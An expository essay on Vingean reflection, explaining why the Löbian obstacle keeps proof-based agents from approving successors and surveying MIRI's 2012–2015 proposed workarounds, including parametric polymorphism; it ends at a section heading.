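# Vingean reflection: how far theory has come in letting agents trust successors they cannot predict

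## The problem of trusting a successor you cannot predict

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent whose particular choices one cannot predict. Usually that agent is a successor, meaning an agent that another agent builds or turns itself into. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, have worked on the subject since 2012. They thought people would probably build a generally intelligent machine that then improved itself or constructed something better, rather than build a superintelligent machine directly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that the reliability of the end product would then depend on how well the first machine reasoned about its replacement. Researchers study Vingean reflection to work out when a machine would be justified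 in trusting a smarter successor.

### Deep Blue and the Vingean principle

In 1997 the chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in a six-game match. In *Deep Blue* (2001), its designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credit the win to several features, including a chip that searched chess positions, a massively parallel system around it, a strong emphasis on search extensions (which follow some lines of play deeper than others) and a complex evaluation function (which scores positions). They understood all of these features but still did not know which moves the machine would play against Kasparov. If they could have worked out its moves themselves, they could have played as well as it did.

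Yet Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to run it. Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry *Vingean reflection* explains that, by reasoning about how Deep Blue searched game trees, they reached a justified but abstract belief that it was "trying to win" and was going about it effectively. They could be more confident about how the game would end than about any particular move.

The same holds for a machine that designs a better machine. A parent agent cannot check what its successor would do in every scenario, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, then working with MIRI, named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had written twenty years earlier about how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than themselves. Under this principle, a theoretical result about trust must not assume that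 the truster can predict what the trusted agent will do.

Vinge's Principle concerns what a reasoner with limited computing power can know in advance about an agent's actions. The problem disappears for a reasoner with unlimited power. One reader of *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its computations on paper. In principle they could, but they would learn the moves only by running Deep Blue, very slowly.

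The standard theory of rational choice is little help with this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every consequence of what it knows. For such an agent, believing that its future actions will be rational amounts to believing that it will follow a particular optimal policy, which it can work out now. Backward induction, the textbook method for planning ahead, also determines what the agent will do in every later contingency before it determines the first move. The question of trust never comes up, because the agent has already done all the thinking that it might have left to its later self.

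A bounded agent has to reason about its successor more abstractly. Yudkowsky writes that in tiling agents theory, this becomes a rule that the agent may refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. (Tiling means that an agent's properties persist because the agent never prefers to change them in itself or its successors.) "The successor will move its rook" breaks the rule because it names a specific action. "For every observation the successor might make, the action it then takes will be safe" obeys the rule because it covers all of the successor's actions without specifying any of them.

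Soares and Fallenstein illustrate how far this problem goes beyond ordinary software checking. Engineers could use existing verification methods to ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general who must run an entire war would be much harder, because a general has far more autonomy and comes up with strategies that nobody listed in advance. Yudkowsky also sees the problem in something as simple as a chess player's decision to think for another minute. The player is trusting thoughts it has not had yet, and would not bother if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing.

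### A suggester and a verifier

MIRI's early work modelled abstract reasoning as formal proof. *New report*, MIRI's announcement of its 2015 overview of the field, acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) also argues that logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and the parent has access to its successor's source code.

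Their design has two components and a default. The agent makes an observation o and must choose an action. A fallback policy f supplies a default action f(o), which might simply be to do nothing. An intelligent but untrusted component, the suggester, tries to find something better. It must return an action a together with a proof, in some fixed formal theory T, of the sentence

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

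where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The verifier then checks the proof, which is a mechanical job. If the proof is valid the agent does a; if it is invalid, or the suggester has returned nothing, the agent does f(o). The suggester can be as clever and as opaque as one likes, since nothing it proposes takes effect without a proof. The architecture closely resembles the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile.

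If such an agent takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as its fallback. The only other actions it takes are those for which T proves the inequality, and with these it does at least as well, provided that what T proves is true. People who trust T can accept this argument and switch the agent on.

Now suppose that the action under consideration is "replace me". After it, a new policy π′ will make the next observation o′ and respond with the action π′(o′). To approve the replacement, the verifier still needs a proof of the same inequality, and Fallenstein and Soares build it from three premises. One describes the effect of the replacement:

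EU(o, a) = P′(err)·EU′(err) + Σ P′(o′)·EU′(o′, π′(o′)).

The sum runs over all possible next observations, each weighted by its probability, and the "err" term covers the chance that something interferes with the agent so that it no longer observes and acts in the normal way. Another premise says that if the successor only ever used its own fallback policy f′, the result would be at least as good as the parent's fallback. Both of these concern the environment, and the authors simply assume that T proves them. The remaining premise concerns the successor itself:

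for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

The last premise is that, whatever the successor observes, it will do at least as well as its own fallback. This premise obeys the Vingean principle because π′(o′) occurs only under "for every o′". Together, the three premises imply the inequality for "replace me".

If the successor is also a suggester with a verifier, the parent should be able to establish that premise by the same two-case argument that persuaded its builders. It can see from the successor's code that the successor acts only on its fallback or on a proof. To finish the argument, it must also establish that what the successor proves is true. The builders, reasoning from outside T, accepted this without much thought, but the parent has to prove it within T, the only theory it has.

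### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example of a formal theory. Its axioms describe zero, the operation of adding one, addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of mathematical induction. Logicians write T ⊢ φ to mean that a theory T proves a sentence φ.

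The sentences of PA are only about numbers, but one can code sentences and proofs as numbers. "There is a proof of φ in PA" then becomes the PA sentence "there is a number with such-and-such arithmetical properties". Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ, and use the same notation for provability in other theories that contain enough arithmetic. Claims about a theory's proofs can therefore be written in the theory's own language. There is still a difference between T ⊢ φ, which is a fact about T that we observe from outside, and □φ, which is a sentence that T may or may not prove.

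A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness asks for more. Take PA and add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent": the resulting theory is consistent, so long as PA is, but it is not sound. Within a theory one can write consistency as the single sentence ¬□(0 = 1). Soundness takes a whole family of sentences, the soundness schema, with one instance for each φ:

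□φ → φ.

The instance for 0 = 1 reads "if a contradiction is provable, then it is true", which is equivalent to asserting that the theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms.

One might hope that the trouble lies in that one strange instance and that a theory could still endorse its own proofs about ordinary matters, such as whether an action is safe. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it cannot, except where the endorsement is idle. His theorem, whose proof belongs with the history of the obstacle named after him, says that if a sufficiently strong theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it already proves φ:

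if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem also has a version inside the theory, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The theorem makes no difference when φ is "1 + 1 = 2", because PA proves φ anyway. But PA does not prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true result in combinatorics, so it also does not prove the conditional "if PA proves this theorem, then it is true". The parent agent wants such conditionals for exactly the statements it has not proved, because it hopes to leave the proving to its successor. This leads to the Löbian obstacle, in which a proof-based agent seems able to trust only successors that reason in a weaker theory than its own.

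Arithmetic is not essential to the result. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for any notion of knowledge or belief that meets three conditions, given sentences that refer to themselves. If the agent believes p and believes "if p then q", it believes q; if it believes something, it believes that it believes it; and it believes every theorem of its logic. Several standard logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents' knowledge and belief meet these conditions, and become inconsistent if they allow such sentences. So replacing the 2014 model's proofs with "beliefs" is unlikely, by itself, to remove the difficulty.

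### Trusting beliefs and trusting actions

The argument for "replace me" contains two different kinds of trust. Write φ(o′, a′) for "after observing o′, action a′ is at least as good as the successor's fallback". Trust in the successor's beliefs is then the claim

for every o′ and a′, □φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′),

with the box now standing for provability in the successor's theory. Trust in its actions is the claim

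for every o′, φ(o′, π′(o′)).

The parent infers the claim about actions from the claim about beliefs by reading the successor's code, which shows that the successor never departs from its fallback without a proof. Without that link the inference fails, because a successor could prove only truths and use them to pursue some other goal. The converse inference also fails, since an agent may act well within a narrow range of tasks while its theory contains falsehoods that don't affect those tasks. In the suggester-verifier design, establishing the link requires almost no extra work, so it is easy to overlook. Later researchers, working with probabilities, had an account of trust in beliefs years before they had a matching account of action.

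*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, notes from a MIRI summer workshop, contains two puzzles that each illustrate one of the two kinds of trust. In the notebook problem, an agent runs short of memory, proves an important and difficult statement, and writes it down. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it must once have proved the statement, but for the usual Löbian reasons it cannot conclude that the statement is true, so it fails to trust its own earlier belief.

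In the imitation problem, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take action a. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, so the question is whether it should do a too without checking a itself. A commenter on the notes thinks it should not. If a perfect predictor told the agent that it was about to do a, the agent could reason that it does only safe things, conclude that a is safe, and do it, whatever a was. The notes now stipulate that the copy reached its decision by itself, or at least that any chain of imitation ends in an agent that did. That seems the right repair, since trusting another agent's action is justified only if some agent in the chain has checked that the action is safe.

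### What a solution has to deliver

A solution must first of all let an agent trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. In *Vingean Reflection*, MIRI's 2015 overview, Fallenstein and Soares say that theoretical work should therefore use formal models that reflect the Vingean principle. They say the usual framework of expected utility maximisation does not reflect it. A theorem about a parent that can simulate its successor may be correct but irrelevant to the problem.

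An agent should also be able to trust a long line of successors without any loss of reasoning strength along the way. Soares and Fallenstein describe the hoped-for inference roughly as follows: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound too. If agents can approve only successors with weaker theories, a machine that tries to improve itself will be able to prove less after each rewrite. The 2014 paper on self-reference considers accepting this restriction for Gödel machines and calls it undesirable.

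The easy way to avoid the loss is for the agent to assume that its successors reason correctly, but this trust can be unsound. *Embedded Agency* observes that agents which trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and will put off tasks forever because they can always do them later, a failure known as the procrastination paradox. A solution has to give the agent enough trust in its successors to accept harmless rewrites, but not so much that it approves terrible ones.

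Finally, the theory has to work for goals that are not pass or fail. The suggester's proof establishes that an action is no worse than the fallback, so if the fallback is to do nothing, a barely useful successor and an excellent one both pass. *Embedded Agency* reported in 2019 that the results so far covered only limited decision procedures such as satisficers, which stop looking once they find an option above some threshold. An agent that has to choose between two acceptable successors, or weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely gain, needs more than a proof that each option is acceptable. The workshop notes had already called for a "Vingean decision theory" that would go beyond pure logic to richer decision problems. Much later, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

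## The Löbian obstacle, found in 2012 and 2013

### A machine that waits for a proof

The suggester-verifier design resembles the self-rewriting machine that Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment by whatever ordinary method its builders chose, and it need not be very good. The other, a proof searcher, generates pairs, each containing a candidate replacement for the machine's software and a proof that switching to it would yield more utility than carrying on unchanged. Once the proof searcher has such a proof, it hands control to the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

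The proofs start from axioms that the builders write into the machine. These describe the hardware, the initial program, what the builders know about the environment, and the utility function, which accounts for the computing resources used, including those used by the proof search. Schmidhuber points out that a program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own source code.

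Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that rewriting now is worth more than waiting for the proof searcher to find something better. The machine compares each rewrite with the status quo, which includes the running searcher and every rewrite it would go on to find. A proof that switching is better than not switching therefore covers all of these alternatives, so the machine won't make a small improvement when waiting would be worth more. Schmidhuber gives a similar answer to the question of what stops a later rewrite from being destructive. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful, taking into account all the later rewrites it makes possible.

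The theorem assumes "consistency of the underlying formal system", but the argument seems to need soundness, at least for statements about utility, because it moves from "the axioms prove that switching is better" to "switching is better". This is a small correction for builders who believe the axioms.

It matters more for the machine. Suppose it considers doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher, which Schmidhuber offers as a rewrite whose value may be easy to prove. A faster searcher makes later rewrites happen sooner, and those will be whichever rewrites the axioms prove useful. To show that it gains by having them sooner, the machine apparently has to show, using only those axioms, that provably useful rewrites really are useful. Schmidhuber does let the machine change its axioms, but his example is adding theorems that already follow from them. This can shorten proofs, but it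 doesn't let the machine prove anything new.

### The parent's argument

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this step in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They refined the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and again at a workshop in April 2013, according to Yudkowsky's release post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. MIRI published a first draft in June 2013, and a later draft is dated 7 October.

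Their agents have goals that are either met or not met. Safe(b) means that carrying out action b leads either to the goal or to nothing of consequence. The parent works in a theory T, and □ again stands for provability in T. The parent takes an action b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in T. Building a child is itself an action, so the parent must first prove in T that building that child is safe in this sense.

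It begins by reading the child's code. Suppose that the child follows the same rule as the parent and uses the same theory. The parent can then prove that, if it builds the child,

for every b, if the child does b, then □Safe(b).

The parent can also prove that nothing of consequence happens if the child does nothing. Neither proof requires the parent to predict the child's actions. The parent only has to verify, for instance, that the child's motors do not move until the checker has accepted a valid proof.

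The parent would like to conclude that

for every b, if the child does b, then Safe(b).

Since an idle child changes nothing of consequence, this would complete the proof that building the child is safe.

The two displayed lines differ only by a box. According to the first, the child has proved that its action is safe; according to the second, the action is safe. To get from one to the other, the parent needs

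for every b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

The parent needs this for every action because it doesn't know which one the child will choose. To use the same argument for other goals and other children, the parent needs it for other formulas too, and so needs the whole soundness schema for T.

*Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, an informal guide to the paper, drew a comment that shows how easy the gap is to miss. The commenter thought it would be enough for the parent to establish that the child never acts without a proof in T that the action is safe, and never builds a child without the same restriction. The parent can establish this by inspecting the child's code, but it then knows only that T proves each action safe, and still cannot conclude that the action is safe.

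### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem shows that T cannot supply the missing step. The proof uses three facts about provability in any theory that contains enough arithmetic.

- (a) If T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can carry out.
- (b) T proves □(ψ → χ) → (□ψ → □χ), because one can join a proof of "if ψ then χ" to a proof of ψ and get a proof of χ.
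- (c) T proves □ψ → □□ψ, which is fact (a) stated within T.

The proof also uses a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, Gödel's technique of coding sentences as numbers yields a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

So L means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of the equivalence that defines L.
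2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by applying (a) to line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the supposition that T proves □φ → φ.
8. L, because line 7 is exactly the condition to which L is equivalent.
9. □L, by applying (a) to line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for every φ without any supposition. Only line 7 uses the supposition that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Three lines later T has proved φ, and no step depends on what φ says. If φ is "0 = 1", the supposition means that T proves its own consistency, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows as a special case.

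Now let φ be Safe(b). If the parent can prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) in T, then T already proves Safe(b). If it can prove that implication for every b, then T proves that every action is safe, even harmful ones. The Löbian obstacle, in its original form, is that a parent whose theory is sound cannot complete the argument unless every action open to the child is in fact safe.

The parent also cannot take the missing step as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares tried this at first in their 2014 paper, giving their agents an axiom that lets them trust future versions of themselves that use the same proof system. They show that this axiom is too powerful. It becomes part of the proof system it lets agents trust, so Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system as well.

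People sometimes confuse the Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from approving an exact copy of itself, with the more familiar limit that some improvements can't be proved to be improvements. Schmidhuber had acknowledged that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power must ignore such improvements. This did not worry him, because if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. In *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant similarly proposes requiring a proof of safety for every modification, and thinks little is lost by rejecting those that are safe but not provably so. Another replies that MIRI's work starts from this proposal, and that the problem with it is not that it rejects some safe modifications. That seems right to me as a reading of the theorem, since an agent could live with missing a few exotic improvements, and being unable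 to approve its own copy is a more serious problem.

### Two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give an example small enough to work by hand. An agent can write a number in each of two registers. It earns $20 if the numbers have sum 8 and product 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses $1,000 for any other setting. The agent should leave the registers alone if it cannot find the answer or merely has a hunch.

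The example judges outcomes as pass or fail instead of scoring them because the paper holds that perfect utility maximisation is impossible in all but the most trivial situations. One commenter on the *Walkthrough* disagreed with this reasoning, arguing that poker players maximise expected utility even though they cannot see all the cards. The commenter thought an agent short of computing time could do the same, using probabilities for the mathematical facts it has not worked out. Several researchers later took this approach.

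Suppose the parent has not solved the puzzle and wants to build a child to solve it. Let S(x, y) mean "x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". The parent reads the child's code and sees that the child writes x and y only after proving S(x, y) in T. To approve the child, the parent must rule out a loss of $1,000, so it needs □S(x, y) → S(x, y) for every pair.

T proves S(2, 6) by calculation, so it also proves the conditional for the pair 2 and 6. For 1 and 7, however, T can prove that S(1, 7) is false, since 1 × 7 is 7, so the conditional amounts to the claim that T does not prove S(1, 7). If T did prove S(1, 7), it would be inconsistent, because it would prove both a sentence and its negation. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including S(1, 7). Trusting the child not to write 1 and 7 is therefore equivalent to believing that T is consistent, which a consistent T cannot prove.

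The same goes for every wrong pair. Even if the parent solved the puzzle and knew that only 2 and 6 work, it could not prove by this argument that the child will write those numbers or nothing. It could follow the child's search step by step to see what the child writes, but that would be predicting the child's action, which the Vingean principle forbids. In this example, the parent needs only one extra axiom, "T is consistent", to approve the child.

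### The descending chain

This suggests giving the parent a stronger theory than the child. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, including its instances for formulas about an arbitrary number. A parent that works in T+1 can approve a child that works in T, because it can prove that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the parent trusts T while reasoning in T+1. A grandparent that works in T+2, which adds the soundness schema for T+1, can approve the parent.

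But each generation uses up a step. A machine that starts in T+100 can approve a successor in T+99, which can approve one in T+98, and so on until the hundredth successor, which uses T. The *Walkthrough* compares this with a telomere, the stretch at the end of a chromosome that shortens as cells divide. A larger starting number only postpones the point at which the steps run out, and a trivial rewrite uses up a step just as an important one does if the agent has to approve it this way.

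Starting from infinity does not avoid the countdown. The ordinals extend the counting numbers: after all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The theory T+ω contains all the axioms of T+1, T+2 and every later finite stage. An agent that works in T+ω can prove the soundness of T+n for any particular n, so it can approve a child in T+1,000 or T+1,000,000. But it cannot prove the soundness of T+ω itself, so it has to choose some finite n for its child, and the countdown from there is finite.

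Starting higher does not help. An agent in T+(ω+2) can have a child in T+(ω+1) and a grandchild in T+ω, but the next descendant must again have a finite number. The ordinals are well-ordered, so every descending sequence of them is finite and every such line of agents ends. A line that starts at ω has no maximum length, because the first agent can choose any finite number for its child.

The agents also become less capable along the way. Goodstein sequences show how much capability they can lose in a single step. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step writes the result using powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and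 the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that all such sequences eventually reach 0.

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that the Goodstein sequence from any particular starting number reaches 0, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove this for all starting numbers at once. PA can, however, prove "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". An agent that works in PA+1 can remove the words "PA proves that" and conclude that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. A child that works in PA cannot reach that conclusion. Suppose a plan is safe only if a certain program halts on every input, and the program runs through the Goodstein sequence from whatever number it receives until it reaches 0. The parent could then approve a plan that its child could not.

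The *Walkthrough* makes the same point with the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones. The player always wins. The paper attributes the extra power of PA+1 to knowing that PA is consistent, but here the agent needs to know that PA is sound. Consistency was enough for the registers because T can refute any wrong pair by calculation. If a Goodstein sequence went on for ever, no finite calculation would reveal it, so PA might wrongly prove that the sequence stops and still be consistent.

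### How much the authors claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they did not expect this difficulty to block AI. Their result concerns a particular way of formalising self-trust, and MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) says the difficulty arises when one builds the formalism "in the most straightforward way". Their paper includes technical ways of avoiding it, such as parametric polymorphism, but they acknowledge in the abstract that these only partly address the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. They also extend the formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows and, very crudely, to probabilistic ones. They leave open what basic rule a self-modifying agent should use to make decisions under uncertainty.

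Some readers doubted that the problem deserved so much attention. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a commenter who found MIRI's picture of general AI mostly reasonable thought it separated self-modification too sharply from everything else. The commenter pointed out that almost any form of learning is a kind of self-modification, and that existing algorithms modify themselves all the time. This is a fair objection to treating the obstacle as a forecast. A learning algorithm that adjusts its own parameters does not first prove that the adjustment is good, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 likewise keeps the idea of a self-rewriting program but replaces the proofs with tests.

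The objection has less force against systems that rely on proofs, which researchers still propose. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that programs able to inspect and modify themselves should have to supply proofs with their modifications, and that progress in verification and large language models makes this idea worth revisiting. If the proof checker stays fixed, people can justify trusting it from outside the system, as the builders of the suggester-verifier agent did. The Löbian obstacle returns if the system has to use its own proofs to justify a successor that will act on proofs in the same theory.

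## Attempts to restore trust inside logic, 2013 to 2015

### A chain with no last step

A line of agents that starts in T+100 eventually ends because each child's number has to be lower than its parent's. Herreshoff found a way to let the line continue forever without any of its theories falling below a fixed level of strength. The theories are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each one proves the soundness of the next.

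The obvious definition is to let Tₙ be PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though each theory is defined in terms of the next and the chain never ends. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon 2013) gives the proof, which is mainly by Will Sawin. It is one of seven short notes that participants wrote during a MIRI workshop in December 2013 or in the days after it (*Results from MIRI's December workshop*).

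The obvious definition makes every theory in the sequence inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves X. Then each Tₙ, which contains PA, proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by an instance of its soundness schema. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is X. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if PA proves X, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Since what PA proves is true, X is true.

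Herreshoff's repair attaches a condition to each soundness axiom. The condition has to be one that PA can verify for any particular n but not for all n at once. Take ZFC, the standard theory of sets, and let C(n) be "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". A computer can check C(n) for any given n, so if ZFC is consistent, PA proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. But "for every n, C(n)" amounts to the consistency of ZFC, which PA cannot prove. Now let Tₙ be PA plus, for every φ, the axiom

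C(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ),

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁ and φ may be about an arbitrary number. Tₙ proves C(n) by calculation, so it proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent in T₀ can build a child in T₁, which can build a child in T₂, with no end. Every theory in the chain contains PA, and since each one can prove the next one sound, each also contains PA+1, PA+2 and every later finite stage. No generation loses the theorem about Goodstein sequences.

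The condition prevents the contradiction because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, there would be a first number N at which C fails. The extra axioms of T_N would then have no effect, so T_N would be no stronger than PA. The theory before it would amount to PA+1, the one before that to PA+2, and so on back to T₀, which would be an ordinary tower of finite height. ZFC can prove all of this. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could also prove that inconsistency, rule out the case in which C fails, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the chain is consistent if ZFC is.

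However, it is not sound. Every agent in the line falsely believes that set theory contains a contradiction, although it can show of any particular number that the number does not encode a proof of one. To see why, let Y be the statement "every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves Y. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If C(n) holds, Tₙ has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ and therefore proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If C(n) fails, ZFC is inconsistent and Tₙ can prove this by calculation. So Y follows from its own provability, and by Löb's theorem PA proves Y.

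This is also why the construction looks artificial. The condition C(n) is unrelated to the successor or its task, and any other family of statements that PA can prove individually but not all together could replace it. In effect, the agents trust their descendants because they believe in a countdown from a number N that does not exist.

### One theory with an unknown number in it

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism makes the countdown explicit and lets every generation use the same theory. Tκ is PA with an extra constant, κ (kappa), that stands for some natural number. No axiom fixes its value. For every φ, Tκ has the axiom

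κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1]),

where □ stands for provability in Tκ itself and φ[κ−1] is φ with κ−1 in place of κ. If Tκ proves "the bridge will stand for κ days" and κ is not zero, then the bridge will stand for κ−1 days.

Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is φ[κ−1] and not φ. Induction on κ shows that, unlike Herreshoff's chain, Tκ is sound whichever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms require nothing, so everything Tκ proves is true at 0. When κ is 1, they require only that the theorems of Tκ be true at 0, which they are, so everything Tκ proves is true at 1 too. The same step extends the result to 2 and every later number.

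An agent that uses Tκ needs a goal that mentions κ. Let S(t, k) mean "nothing harmful happens during the k steps that begin with step t". S(t, 0) is automatically true because it covers no steps. At step t, an agent takes an action only after proving in Tκ that the action leads to S(t, κ).

Suppose the agent wants to build a child that will act at step t+1 by the same rule. The parent knows from the child's code that the child will act only if it proves S(t+1, κ), and will otherwise do nothing of consequence. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom lets the parent infer S(t+1, κ−1) from the fact that the child has proved S(t+1, κ). Building the child is itself harmless, so step t is also safe, which gives S(t, κ). The parent therefore has the proof it needed without referring to any particular action of the child's.

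With three generations, A acts at step 1, B at step 2 and C at step 3. C builds no successor and only carries out a plan.

- C proves directly that its plan leads to S(3, κ).
- B knows only that C will act on some proof of S(3, κ). It infers S(3, κ−1), adds its own harmless step and obtains S(2, κ).
- A knows only that B will act on some proof of S(2, κ). It infers S(2, κ−1), adds its own harmless step and obtains S(1, κ).

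If κ is 5, A's conclusion covers steps 1 to 5. It depends on B's conclusion with κ at 4, which covers steps 2 to 5, and B's depends on C's with κ at 3, which covers steps 3 to 5. If κ is 2, A's conclusion covers only steps 1 and 2, and not what C does at step 3. Someone who accepts Tκ from outside can choose κ as large as they like and conclude that this line of agents will never do harm. A cannot conclude this from its proof, because the proof establishes S(1, κ) only for a κ that A knows nothing about, not S(1, k) for every k.

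The main complaint against parametric polymorphism is that the agent reasons as if grounds for trust ended after κ steps. For all it knows, its descendants beyond that point could be using an inconsistent theory, but it builds them anyway because its goal does not extend that far. The designers get an agent that behaves well forever, but only by giving it a goal that is narrower than theirs and that it has no reason to widen.

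Parametric polymorphism can also lead to a loss of mathematical strength. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a note by Fallenstein entitled "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism", and the axioms of Tκ show how such a loss can arise. Since those axioms have no effect when κ is 0, Tκ proves nothing about ordinary mathematics that PA doesn't. To prove more, an agent has to assume a lower bound on κ. With κ ≥ 1 it can prove everything that PA+1 proves, with κ ≥ 2 everything that PA+2 proves, and so on.

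Suppose the designers give A the extra axiom κ ≥ 5. If B has the same axiom and proves φ, A can infer φ[κ−1] only if κ−1 ≥ 5, and A does not know that κ ≥ 6. A can make the inference if B has κ ≥ 4 instead, but then C can have only κ ≥ 3, so the axioms form a descending chain again. The agents can avoid the chain by having no such axiom, but then no generation knows more pure mathematics than PA provides. Model polymorphism, the variant that MIRI later tried out in a theorem prover, also leaves the number of remaining steps unspecified.

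### An oracle and a transfinite kappa

In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy tried to let agents pursue goals that do not mention κ, such as outputting m² at every step m. Her agents can consult an oracle, a black box that always answers yes to questions of the form "is κ greater than n?". An agent may take an action if, for some n, the oracle has answered yes and Tκ proves "if κ > n, then this action achieves the goal". Kosoy wanted such goals because she was working towards agents that maximise expected utility. If an agent's utility depended only on the next κ steps, and nothing was known about κ, the agent could prove no useful bounds on that utility.

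These agents still take κ to be an ordinary number. They therefore expect some distant descendant to ask the oracle about a large enough n, get the answer no, and be unable to build a child as capable as itself. In fact the oracle never answers no. Kosoy called the agents' expectation a delusion and found the same problem in the work of the mathematician Nik Weaver, described below.

To fix this, Kosoy let κ be an ordinal instead of a natural number. An agent that could verify that this ordinal was at least ω would know that its line of descendants had no end. A commenter objected that every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line could be arbitrarily long but not infinite. Kosoy replied that her ordinals did not descend, because at each generation the question put to the oracle changed but the ordinal did not. She herself reported a different flaw. Each use of the soundness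 axiom replaces κ with κ−1, but an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor, so the proof fails there. She withdrew the transfinite version and kept the version with natural numbers.

The same commenter asked what the oracle's answers mean in logical terms. If an agent could use them all together as the axiom "for every n, κ > n", its theory would be inconsistent, because κ is a number. If it can use each answer but not all of them together, they serve the same purpose as C(n) in Herreshoff's chain. Kosoy agreed that her oracle version is closer to that chain than to Fallenstein's original. The oracle version loses no mathematical strength and does not depend on an arbitrary choice of formula.

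### Loosening the rule for acting

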